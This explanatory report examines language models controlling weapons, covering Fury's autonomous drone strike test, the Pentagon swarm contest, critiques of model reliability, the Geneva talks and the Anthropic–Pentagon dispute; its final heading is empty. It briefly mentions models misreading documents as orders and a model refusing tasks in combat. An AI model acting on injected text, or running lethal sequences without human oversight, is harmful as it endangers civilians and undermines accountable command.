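# Language Models in Control of Weapons: Reliability over Long Sequences of Decisions

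## What it means for a language model to control a weapon

A large language model, like the one behind ChatGPT, is a neural network trained to predict text, and often images, and then trained further to follow instructions. Armed forces and defence companies now want to use the same kind of model for military work, such as turning a spoken order into commands for drones, suggesting what to strike, and running a mixed group of vehicles. Under a January 2026 strategy, the Pentagon seeks to bring AI agents into everything from campaign planning to targeting, according to a Bloomberg report in the Los Angeles Times, *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon's drone swarm competition*. This work is difficult because it can involve dozens or thousands of decisions in a row, with no person checking each one.

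In February 2026 the magazine WIRED reported on a small-scale example, a test in central California of Fury, a system built by the start-up Scout AI, and TechSpot retells the sequence. An operator entered a single order. A model with more than 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) planned the mission and handed parts of it to models of about 10 billion parameters, which ran on a ground vehicle and several drones. The vehicle drove to its waypoint and released the drones. The whole run took minutes and ended when one of the drones flew at an unarmed truck and destroyed it with an explosive charge.

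### How a text predictor comes to act

A language model works in units of text called tokens, each a word or part of a word. The model uses all the text so far to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. Software picks one token and adds it to the text. This process repeats, sometimes thousands of times, until the answer is complete.

The software usually picks each token at random according to the tokens' probabilities, which is called sampling. Suppose a model receives a drone's camera image with the words "The vehicle at the crossing is a" and assigns 70% to "truck", 20% to "bus" and 10% to "tank" (invented figures). Over many identical requests, three in ten answers will be something other than "truck". A setting called temperature controls how spread out the probabilities are. The software divides each token's score z by the temperature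 T before converting it to a probability, so the probability of token i is exp(zᵢ/T) divided by the sum of exp(zⱼ/T) over all tokens j. If the figures above hold at T = 1, halving the temperature changes them to about 91%, 7% and 2%. As T approaches zero, the probability of picking the top-scoring token approaches 100%.

A low temperature makes the answer more repeatable but not necessarily correct. If "truck" scores highest when the vehicle is a bus, the low-temperature model will call it a truck almost every time. The scores also depend on the input in ways nobody wrote down, so a change in camera angle or wording can reorder them.

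The model described so far only produces text. It becomes an agent when other software treats the text as a command, carries it out and returns the result to the model, which then produces the next command. One pass through this loop is a step. The model's input at each step, including the record of earlier steps, is its context. Scout AI (2026), the maker of Fury, says that Fury works this way, reading the documentation for each vehicle and then writing structured instructions that the vehicle's existing control software can execute. The company calls Fury a vision-language-action model. Flaherty, in *Swarm control*, explains that this type of model takes in video of a robot's surroundings and a text instruction, and outputs instructions for the robot to carry out.

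Each step in the loop depends on the output of earlier steps, so an error can carry forward. If the small model on one drone labels a bus as the target truck, its report enters the large model's context as a plain statement that a drone has found the truck. The large model may then send a second drone there, and even flawless planning would result in a strike on a bus.

### The kill chain and the rules that apply to it

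Military planners break an attack into a sequence they call the kill chain. The US Air Force has used a six-part version since the late 1990s, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Finding means detecting a possible target, fixing means establishing its exact location, and tracking means following it as it moves. In the "target" step, according to Sandboxx's *What is a kill chain and why it matters for modern militaries*, the force chooses the weapon and the platform that will launch it. It then engages by using force, and afterwards assesses the damage. People also use "targeting" more broadly, to mean identifying, selecting and ranking what may be attacked. Most of the dispute over language models concerns engagement and targeting in this broader sense.

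Fury's test covered nearly all of the chain. NextGen Defense describes company footage in which drones scouted for the target and shared sensor data, one drone attacked, and another kept watch and generated a report for the commander. The system that carried out the strike therefore also supplied the first account of whether the strike had worked.

Three rules of the law of war bear on every attack, whatever the weapon:

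- Distinction: attackers may direct force only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects.
- Proportionality: they may not attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
- Precautions in attack: they must do what is feasible to verify the target and to spare civilians, and must call off or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or that the harm would be excessive.

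The duty to call off an attack makes the last point at which a person could have stopped it very important in any use of a language model.

### Four roles for a model

Here, a model "decides" something only in the sense that its output determines what happens, with no human choice in between. By this definition, a model can hold four quite different positions in the kill chain.

In the most modest form of control, the model only translates. A commander speaks or types an order and the model rewrites it as machine instructions. The commander can stop the action by checking the rewritten order before it goes out, if the interface shows it, or by countermanding it later. How much the software has to decide depends on the order. Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* quotes sample orders from the guidance for a Pentagon contest.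 One arranges five craft in a formation. Another has vehicles hold position and wait "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo", and if the commander hasn't defined "threat", the software will have to judge what counts as one. Strachan writes in *Team Players*, an article on the same contest, that robots need exact tasking while language models tend to fill gaps with assumptions, so a slight difference in phrasing could change what the machines do.

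A model can also provide decision support, recommending targets earlier in the chain while a person decides whether to strike. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes two Israeli systems that do this. Lavender scores individual people on features such as phone records, social media connections and frequent changes of address, and ranks them by the inferred likelihood that they pose a threat. Gospel does similar work for buildings and infrastructure. Neither description mentions a language model, but a language model in the same role would also produce a list of candidate targets. Israel states that a human operator must approve every lethal action. Such an operator can stop an attack by rejecting the recommendation at any point before the weapon is launched. Wood and colleagues doubt that this is always a real check, because a recommendation lets people offload the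 choice of who may live or die, and the way a screen presents it can incline them to accept.

In the third role, the model directs several machines at once and is usually called an orchestrator. A person sets the goal and perhaps approves a plan. The model then decides which vehicle goes where and when, and changes the plan as reports come in. A person can intervene only while someone is watching and the radio link works. Because the link may fail, the contest guidance quoted by Breaking Defense requires an orchestrator to work with intermittent connections, and perhaps eventually with no cloud access. The guidance also requires a truthful display of the state of communications, "preventing false assumptions of control". This suggests that its drafters expected operators to believe, at times, that they could stop something when they could not.

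Finally, a model can decide to engage. Its output releases the weapon, and the last human decision is to start the mission. A system that needs no human action after activation is a fully autonomous weapon. A person can stop such a weapon only by intervening after the software selects a target and before impact, which in Fury's case probably left only seconds.

Real systems are hard to classify. In January 2026 the Pentagon released a video of an experiment called Swarm Forge, in which one lead drone and three expendable ones struck three simulated tanks. The narrator said the lead drone would identify what to hit. Auterion, the company whose software coordinated the drones, told Breaking Defense that a human operator had designated the targets and left the details to the AI. These accounts give the AI different roles, but the flight would look the same on video in either case.

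Fury is hard to classify for a related reason. Its large model translated an order and directed the machines, but it is unclear whether it also decided to engage. A person ordered the destruction of a vehicle, and software selected which object in the camera's view to treat as that vehicle. If the person's order is the choice that counts, a human decided, but the software can still fail to distinguish a military target from a civilian object. US policy, in Directive 3000.09, does not settle the question by itself. Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* (2026) points out that the directive calls for human judgment over the use of force, which is a looser standard than direct human control.

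### Older autonomous weapons, and models that only write code

Weapons that fire without a person approving each shot are decades old. In its automatic mode, the Phalanx gun on American warships tracks incoming objects by radar and fires at those whose speed and course meet set criteria. Weapons such as the American Shrike missile and the Israeli Harpy home in on radar emissions. Some newer anti-ship missiles can pick out a particular vessel from a group. Wood and colleagues classify both kinds of missile as weapons that make the final selection of a target themselves, within parameters people set beforehand.

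Such weapons can kill the wrong people. A radar-seeking missile, for example, cannot detect who is standing beside the antenna. But engineers can write its rule on a page and test it on edge cases, and a commander who knows the rule can roughly predict what will trigger the weapon and keep it away from places where that would be a disaster. With Fury, the operator gives a goal in ordinary language, and the model generates the steps during the mission. New Atlas' *Fury platform brings agentic AI to battlefield drones* contrasts an instruction to move forward ten metres with an instruction to find the red vehicle, which leaves the method to the machine and may lead it to send out other drones as scouts. This flexibility is the selling point, but it also introduces a kind of failure that the older weapons did not have. Researchers quoted in Defense One (2026) observe that an agent can misinterpret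 an instruction, whereas a drone following waypoints cannot.

Some weapons fall in between, such as South Korea's Cheongeom anti-tank missile. In an emergency, it can lock on to a fixed target without its operator, using an image recogniser trained on more than 800,000 frames. Wood and colleagues calculate that this is less than ten hours of video at ordinary film speed, and ask whether that is enough for a weapon meant to destroy vehicles with people inside. The recogniser learned its rule from data, so it too can err in ways its makers did not foresee. But its task is narrow. It matches an image and steers, without interpreting an order or making a plan that later steps depend on. Wood and colleagues argue from cases like these that a criticism of one military AI system often does not apply to another. Reassurance calls for the same caution, since a good record with ship defence guns is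 very little evidence that an agent would be reliable.

A language model can also contribute to a weapon without controlling it. An engineer might ask one for a piece of flight-control code, then review, test and freeze the code before the weapon enters service. A bug that survives may still be lethal, but people have had months to look for it, and the language model is not running when the weapon flies. Fury's model also writes something close to code, but it does so during the mission, and the vehicles execute the result at once.

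### What one destroyed truck proves

Scout AI emphasizes the human role more than TechSpot does. According to the company, Fury submits a plan to the commander for approval before executing anything, and a human operator supervises throughout. TechSpot reports that the system carried out the kill sequence with no human intervention in real time. Both accounts can be true. The commander approves a plan, the vehicles set off, a drone identifies the truck, and Fury then "autonomously sequences follow-on actions", in the company's words. On this reading, the commander approved the plan before any drone had located the truck, so the approval could not have covered the judgment that this particular object was the right target. Supervision might have covered it, if the operator had a clear picture and enough time to object. The company's release does not say how much time the operator had.

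The test is very weak evidence of reliability. A system that failed half its missions would still pass a single trial half the time, and the release gives no count of earlier attempts. The company also chose the target, an unarmed truck. Published descriptions of the equipment differ, with NextGen Defense describing several ground vehicles and the company describing one. The test's short length matters more here, because a mission of a few minutes reveals little about how the same models would behave after hours of accumulated reports and revised plans.

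The demonstration still shows that general-purpose models, retrained for the job, can carry out an order given in ordinary language, using real hardware, through to the explosion. Scout AI itself estimated that the system needed at least another year of development before it was ready to deploy. Michael Horowitz, a University of Pennsylvania professor and former Pentagon official who thinks the United States has to pursue military AI to stay competitive, told WIRED that verifying the reliability and security of such models is difficult.

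### The Pentagon's drone swarm contest

Scout AI is one of many companies working in this area, and the Pentagon is funding the general idea. The Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) opened a contest on 13 January 2026 with up to $100 million in awards. The unit, which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, runs the contest with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a body under Special Operations Command. They want software that turns a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into action by a fleet of vehicles from different makers. Companies that fail a round are eliminated, and those that perform well can move straight to follow-on contracts. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, the head of the warfare group, called the human "the ethical decision maker" and said that person must always understand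 what the system is doing and why.

The contest was planned to run in five phases over six months, according to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*. The first phase involves only software, and live vehicles come later. According to the Los Angeles Times, the Pentagon then lists "target-related awareness and sharing" and finally "launch to termination". The contest therefore starts with translation and is meant to extend to the last stage of the kill chain.

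OpenAI's reported role in it is much more limited. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that its technology would only translate commanders' voice commands into digital instructions, and would not be used for operating the swarm, integrating weapons or targeting. OpenAI made no bid of its own. A spokesperson said that two partners had chosen to include its open-source model in their bids and that any use would have to follow OpenAI's policies. That limit may be hard to maintain. A graphic in one of the bids, led by the contractor Applied Intuition, places OpenAI's software in a box marked "Orchestrator", between the human and the machines, although the document assigns the orchestration software itself to another firm, Noda AI. SpaceX and xAI, by contrast, are reportedly working together on the entire project. Some defence officials told Bloomberg that generative AI should be limited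 to translation and should not control the drones' behaviour.

The contest has no winner yet. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports that on 19 November 2026, some ten months after the launch, the Pentagon announced that the programme had advanced and that it would publish results when the contest ends. ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* adds that evaluators test entries live and weigh whether the software lightens the operator's workload and can integrate different kinds of vehicle. Neither report mentions measuring how often an orchestrator gets an order wrong, or whether it does so more often as a mission goes on.

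## The view that language models should never choose targets or fire

Some critics hold that language models should never choose targets or release weapons, even if an orchestrator's makers published its error rate. The technical argument is that fabrication and unpredictability are inherent in how language models work, so better models will not remove them. The legal argument is that distinction and proportionality require a judgement of context that software cannot make. The moral argument is that a machine should not decide to kill, however accurate it is. Only the technical argument depends on how well models perform, so only that argument could weaken as they improve.

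### Fabrication as part of the method

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, worked on the safety of nuclear and aviation systems before turning to AI. She told Hendrix, Jahangir and Lennett (2026), for *Key Questions on the Role of Technology*, that language models inherently produce "hallucinations", or fabricated outputs, because they are probabilistic. She added that they are unlikely to solve tasks outside their training data. War keeps producing situations that nobody has recorded, and on this view a model is most likely to fail in those situations, when an army most needs it.

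A language model generates false sentences the same way it generates true ones, token by token, and nothing in that process checks them against the world. Khlaaf gives an example in Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*. The Israeli military used a language model to translate intercepted Arabic, and the model mistranslated a word like "payment" as "payload". The mistake put people on a target list, though someone caught it.

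The argument shows that the error rate will not reach zero, but not that it must stay high, so the case for a permanent ban also needs a premise about what error rate would be acceptable. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, look for one in safety engineering. They cite a scale of safety levels that starts at 90% and ends above 99.99%, where a system fails between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000 demands. They reject average human performance as the standard because AI fails in ways that are "distinctly and unpredictably different" from human failure.

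That refusal is open to challenge. Khlaaf and Myers West themselves point out that the classic work on risk did not compare systems with human error because people could not do the work of the systems it studied, such as nuclear plants. Soldiers can do the work of a targeting model, and no army requires them to be right 99.99% of the time. A numerical threshold also implies that a model that met it would be acceptable. Khlaaf's engineering standard therefore supports banning a system until someone proves it safe, which is a weaker conclusion than "never".

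### Where the 50% figure comes from

Khlaaf often gives an accuracy figure when she makes this argument. In March 2026 she told Hendrix and colleagues that generative AI fabricates outputs "often at a rate of 50% accuracy", without naming a task, a model or a test. Two weeks later, in PBS's *The Hidden Dangers of AI in Modern Warfare* (2026), she said the accuracy of Maven, the Pentagon's targeting platform, was as low as 30% in some situations, then gave 50% as an average for "these models". Gupta (2026) reports in *Streamlining the kill chain* that she gave figures of "as low as 50%" for language models and 25–30% for Israeli targeting systems. In the later interview with Democracy Now!, she gave a baseline of 30 to 60% in a discussion of several kinds of AI chained together.

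Only the Maven figure has a traceable source. US officials told Bloomberg that Maven's accuracy could drop below 30% in some conditions, according to Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*. The figure probably describes image recognition, since Maven began in 2017, well before the Pentagon added a language model to it. Khlaaf's other example on PBS was an Air Force targeting model that its users thought was 90% accurate but that scored 25% in practice. That example also comes from her discussion of vision systems.

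The 50% figure therefore does not measure anything identifiable about language models in targeting. It is also out of date as a general description of them, because the leading models of late 2026 answer far more than half the questions correctly on many demanding tests. But those tests do not measure how well a model can tell a bus from a missile launcher through smoke, so they do not show how accurate models would be at targeting. Results from drone warfare do not show this either. War Room (2025) reports that AI raised the strike accuracy of drones in Ukraine from 30–50% to around 80%, but this appears to measure how often drones hit their targets, not whether the targets were chosen correctly.

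Even a sound accuracy figure could mislead. Khlaaf compares 50% to a coin flip, which is right only when there are two equally likely answers. A high figure can mislead too. Suppose 1,000 vehicles cross an area, of which ten are missile launchers and the rest are civilian (invented numbers). A model that finds all ten launchers and mislabels 5% of the civilian vehicles as launchers is about 95% accurate. But it flags roughly 50 civilian vehicles, so about five out of six vehicles it flags are civilian. Anyone judging such a system needs to know what share of the flagged objects are lawful targets, and neither Khlaaf's figure nor a general test score provides that.

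### Orders in ordinary language

In *AI and the Limits of Natural Language for Command*, a paper from the Australian Army's research centre, Freestone (2026) argues that ordinary language is unfit for commanding machines. In a programming language, each symbol has one meaning and the programmer must spell out everything the computer needs. Ordinary language leaves the listener to fill in most of that. Freestone borrows an example from the psychologist Steven Pinker: Ralph is an elephant, elephants live in Africa, and elephants have tusks. A reader concludes that Ralph shares Africa with the other elephants but has his own tusks, although the sentences state neither fact. Military orders have the same gaps. A commander might not mention avoiding casualties, because everyone with the same training already knows to do so.

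Armies know the danger from disasters such as the Charge of the Light Brigade, which followed from a vague order. They limit it by using standard vocabulary and fixed formats and by reading orders back. Freestone recommends similar measures for language models but finds a drawback in each. Rigid formats take away the flexibility that makes the models useful. Having a model restate its task before acting takes time and does not guarantee that it will then do what it restated. Language models also receive instructions and information through the same channel, so a model can treat a sentence in a document it is reading as an order. Freestone concludes that the models will improve but that language will not become a more reliable medium for giving them orders.

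But soldiers also take orders in ordinary language, and armies let them kill on those orders. Freestone answers that people are trustworthy partly because they fear punishment and feel guilt, and that an army cannot court-martial a machine. This argument is about accountability and would hold even if language were perfectly clear. Sentences may always be ambiguous, but skill at resolving the ambiguity can improve, and Freestone accepts that a model able to learn from long work with one user would misunderstand less. The paper makes a strong case for checking how a model has understood an order before any weapon moves, but a weaker one that no model could ever understand well enough.

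### Judgements with no answer key

Distinction depends partly on recognition, which researchers can measure. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025), for example, scores models on how often they pick civilian targets in simulated conflicts. In other cases, distinction depends on what an action means. Al Bayan's *من يقرر إطلاق النار؟*, an Arabic account of recent UN talks, gives the International Committee of the Red Cross's example of a fighter who drops his weapon and surrenders. He gains the law's protection within seconds, and recognising this may require understanding a gesture in its setting. In *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (2026), written for the treaty campaign of the non-profit Future of Life Institute, Anna Hehir argues that autonomous weapons cannot do this because algorithms perceive "patterns, not context". Her claim is about ability,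 so a future model might prove it wrong.

The legal argument is stronger when it rests on proportionality. To apply the rule, software would need to estimate the civilian harm, assign a value to the target and weigh one against the other. Khlaaf and Myers West describe an Israeli algorithm that estimated the number of civilians in an area from mobile phone data, and so missed children without phones and anyone whose battery had run out. Better data could fix that error, but it would not show how much civilian harm a target justifies, because the law sets no such amount. The law leaves that judgment to a commander in the circumstances of the attack, so there is no list of right answers against which to score a model.

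Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) raises a related worry about software that only advises. It argues that turning such assessments into numerical thresholds narrows a commander's judgement and steers it towards the machine's choice. Its remedy, however, is to assess whether systems are fit for purpose in the conditions where armies use them, rather than to ban them. The legal argument does not lead to a complete ban either. A commander could make the judgement beforehand, for a small area and a short time, and leave only the recognition of targets to software. That judgement becomes less reliable the more the situation can change before the weapon strikes.

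Hehir also doubts that the existing rules are enough. The law applies to each strike separately, and a strike that kills ten civilians can be lawful. An army that used AI to carry out a thousand such strikes in a day would kill thousands of civilians without breaking the law. This objection applies even if the software identifies every target correctly.

### The objection to an accurate machine

UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called for a global ban on "killer robots", describing them as "politically unacceptable, morally repugnant", according to a UN News headline cited in EGIC's *A Remodelled War at Scale*. The moral objection applies equally to a machine that never mistakes a civilian for a soldier. People who hold it believe that a human being should decide whether to take a life, be able to hesitate, and answer for the decision. Supporters of a ban have to accept that it would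 lead to more civilian deaths if an accurate model would kill fewer civilians than the soldiers it replaced. Test results cannot settle the disagreement, because people can accept the same results and still disagree about whether a machine should make the decision.

Khlaaf's case does not rest on this objection. She told Democracy Now! that AI does only what people build it to do, and that describing machines as having intentions helps companies and commanders avoid blame. One of her examples is a US airstrike in Iraq in February 2024 that killed a 20-year-old student, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. Gupta reports that the US military said it had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in the strike. But Khlaaf also told PBS that recording when AI makes a recommendation is technically trivial. That failure is an argument for requiring armies to keep such records, which they could do without giving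 up the software.

Better performance may even make matters worse. Hehir argues that a system able to tell friend from foe could also pick out particular people or groups to kill, and that cheap copies could reach repressive regimes and terrorists.

### Who would ban what

More than 200 organisations, led by Access Now and Amnesty International, make the broadest demand. They want governments and companies to stop using AI in the kill chain immediately, according to Gadget Review's *200 Groups Demand Ban on AI in Military Kill Chains*. Glenton's *Hundreds of human rights orgs demand end to military AI use* (2026) dates their open letter to June 2026 and quotes a definition of the kill chain that starts with finding a target. Their demand therefore covers even software that only advises, while others want much narrower limits.

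| Who | What they would rule out | What they would still allow |
|---|---|---|
| Access Now and co-signatories | All AI in the kill chain | Uses outside it |
| Khlaaf | Language models near any targeting | Uses without life-or-death consequences |
| Freestone | Language models in battlefield decisions or autonomous operations | Low-stakes work such as summaries and translation |
| Hehir | Autonomous weapons without meaningful human control | Systems with verified reliability, legal review and strict limits on use |
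| Red Cross | Autonomous weapons that target people directly or have unpredictable effects | Other autonomous weapons, under restrictions |

The Red Cross wants to ban some autonomous weapons but "not to prohibit them all", as Laurent Gisel, one of its legal heads, told Gault (2026) for *AI Is Already 'Amplifying the Destruction' of War*. According to Al Bayan, it defines an autonomous weapon as one that chooses its own target, so the person who activates it may know what kind of target it seeks but not whom it will hit or when. For autonomous weapons outside the two groups it wants banned, the Red Cross wants limits on the types of target, the area and the time of operation, and an effective way to switch the weapon off. A ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles could presumably stay in service under those limits.

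If fabrication makes a language model's effects unpredictable, the Red Cross would ban it even if it attacks only vehicles. If engineers can show that a model that attacks only vehicles behaves predictably within set limits, the restrictions would apply instead. A model that recommends targets to a person falls outside the definition, although Gisel wants limits on support systems that remove people from the kill chain. Khlaaf calls that boundary superficial because people tend to approve what the software recommends.

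### What governments agreed in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. On 21 November 2026, at the end of a five-day conference in Geneva, they agreed to start writing rules. A group of government experts has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The instrument might be a binding protocol or a non-binding text. The states did not agree in advance to ban any class of weapon.

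Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a protocol that would prohibit some autonomous weapons, restrict others and keep people responsible for the use of force. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules. However, the convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision.

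The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules. According to Al Bayan, which draws on Reuters, they consider existing humanitarian law sufficient. Russia also objected to the agenda and wanted to confine statements by the European Union and other observers to one session at the end of the week. Its objections caused several formal meetings to be cancelled, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference's president told reporters some delegations had refused the verb "negotiate" in the mandate, so the conference settled on "develop".

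Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement and said that a binding treaty remained possible. The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one and noted that 163 states had backed a call for negotiations at the UN General Assembly in October, Anews reports. The consensus rule will still apply when the experts finish in 2028. Some observers already want states to consider negotiating outside the convention, where the United States and Russia would have no veto. However, a treaty without them would not bind two of the main military powers.

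## The view that language models are not yet reliable enough

Some critics accept that a language model might one day run a fully autonomous weapon, but think that present models and safeguards do not justify it. The best-known version of this view comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. On 26 February 2026, during a contract dispute with the Pentagon (now officially the Department of War), Amodei refused to let it use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans (*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, 2026). He called such surveillance incompatible with democratic values, an objection that a better model would not remove, but wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense".

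### Unreliable models and missing guardrails

Amodei claims that today's leading models are not reliable enough to control weapons and would endanger both soldiers and civilians. In an interview excerpted in WBUR's *Why the Pentagon wants AI without guardrails* (2026), he spoke of a "basic unpredictability" that nobody has solved technically. Researchers can test this claim, and better models could make it false.

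His second claim is that such weapons need "proper guardrails, which don't exist today", though his statement does not list any. In the interview he described a large army of drones with no soldiers deciding whom to shoot, and said that people need to discuss how to oversee it. This worry would remain even if the drones never hit the wrong target, because a perfectly obedient drone would carry out an unlawful order that a soldier could refuse. Strict oversight, in turn, would not make a model better at recognising a truck. Amodei's position therefore requires progress on both reliability and oversight.

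People who do not sell language models have reached similar conclusions. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, wrote that nobody should consider any language model "in its current form" for a fully autonomous lethal weapon. Marcus reprinted his comments in *Retired US Air Force General Jack Shanahan on the Anthropic-Pentagon tensions*. The defence officials that The Decoder mentions would go further, limiting generative AI to translating commands and not letting a model control a drone at all.

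Anthropic entered the Pentagon's drone swarm contest with a proposal for Claude to translate a commander's intent into digital commands, without autonomous targeting, according to ThePrint's *Anthropic made pitch in $100 million autonomous drone swarm contest* (2026).

### Whether a model in the cloud can direct a weapon

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) lists using the company's technology to direct autonomous weapons as a red line. The contract clause it quotes is narrower, ruling out "independently" directing such weapons only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

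The clause therefore depends on what the other rules require. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* points out that Directive 3000.09, which the contract cites, prohibits neither autonomous nor semi-autonomous weapons. OpenAI answers that the contract refers to the laws and policies in force today, so the Pentagon could not loosen the limit by rewriting them. That protects against a weaker directive in future, but the current one does not prohibit autonomous weapons.

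OpenAI also relies on a technical barrier. Its models run only in cloud data centres, not on "edge devices" such as a computer aboard a drone. The company argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. This is plausible for the last moments of an attack, because an enemy can jam the radio link and the weapon must then operate without it.

A target can be chosen much earlier. Suppose a model in a data centre reviews video from a scout drone, selects one vehicle, and sends its position and picture to an armed drone. A small image recogniser on the armed drone then steers it to the vehicle. The link has to last only until the message arrives, and a delay of a few seconds might not matter. If nobody approved the choice, the language model selected the target while running entirely in the data centre. Transformer describes a similar division of labour in drones of the kind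 already used in Ukraine, where a cheap on-board computer makes split-second visual judgements and everything else happens in the cloud. Running a model only in the cloud makes it hard for the model to guide a weapon through jamming, but does not prevent it from choosing the weapon's target.

Because OpenAI runs the model itself, it can see some of how the Pentagon uses it. The company says that its staff and its classifiers, programs that flag forbidden requests, can verify that nobody crosses its red lines. According to Transformer, a source who knew of the negotiations disputed this in The Verge, saying that a classifier could not confirm that a person had reviewed a strike and that OpenAI could not block a use the government considered lawful. OpenAI says it keeps full control of its safety systems, which conflicts with the source's claim about blocking. The source is probably right about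 human review, since a request to rank six vehicles looks the same whether or not an officer reads the answer. The cloud restriction also would not cover the open-source OpenAI model in two of the drone swarm bids, because contractors can run such a model on their own computers.

Anthropic prohibited the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare outright, but it had no technical way to enforce the ban and could not see directly how the Pentagon used the model, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

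### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In September 2025 the Pentagon insisted on access to it for "all lawful uses", according to an Anthropic petition quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Anthropic dropped every restriction except the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all Pentagon contracts for AI services allow "any lawful use", and on 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree.

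Anthropic rejected the final offer. According to *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a ‘liar’ with a ‘God complex’* (Nolan, 2026), a spokesperson said the offer's wording would let the Pentagon disregard the safeguards at will. The Pentagon had said publicly that it did not intend to remove humans from targeting decisions. The immediate dispute was therefore more about who could rule out a weapon that selects targets without humans than about any weapon the Pentagon admitted to planning.

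On 27 February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. He did so formally in early March, under two different laws. Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts, which reached opposite results:

- On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, struck down one designation. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government would probably appeal.
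- On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, and not for its views, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

The courts differed partly because they applied different laws. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the law in the California case concerns sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers "any person" who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority in Washington decided that training Claude to decline certain tasks was manipulation, whatever the motive. Neither court had to decide whether a language model is fit to control a weapon.

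Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. The government urged the court to refuse on 18 November, according to Foretek in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Two days later, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case, because since 2018 it had reversed three major panel rulings that had favoured the executive.

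Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC on the same day that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him objecting to terms that he said barred battlefield management and weapons development. The terms he described are much broader than the two limits in the court record.

### A company's power over a government's choices

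Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations. Voters can't remove a software supplier the way they can remove a government that fights badly. As evidence, Michael cited a meeting in December 2025 at which he says Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. Waiting for a company's permission could be disastrous in a battle. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy.

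Amodei replies that the Pentagon makes military decisions, that Anthropic has never objected to a particular operation, and that the company would help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The California court also noted that the Pentagon is free to choose another supplier. One developer's refusal to sell is a weak veto if a competitor will accept the buyer's terms, and OpenAI reached a deal within hours. Refusal would be an effective veto if every leading developer held to the same limit, and OpenAI says that several others generally share its red lines.

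A model that refuses in the middle of an operation is a more serious concern. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority in Washington that a defence system supported by Claude might "fail to engage" because Anthropic could enforce its restrictions through training. Lin found that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it. Both points can be true, because a model could learn before delivery to refuse certain tasks, then refuse them in combat without any action by the company. Anthropic's best answer is that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it, but those tests would have to include the situations where a model might refuse.

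Amodei's argument for caution also helped the Pentagon in court. At a hearing in May, two of the three judges suggested that the unpredictability of AI, together with the government's distrust of Anthropic, could justify excluding the company, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). But unpredictability alone cannot explain why the Pentagon singled out Anthropic, because the government conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

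In the Future of Life Institute's *Statement from Max Tegmark on the Department of War’s ultimatum* (2026), Tegmark, the institute's founder, praises Anthropic's refusal but argues that basic rights should not depend on a company's internal policy and that lawmakers should set the limits.

### No stated threshold

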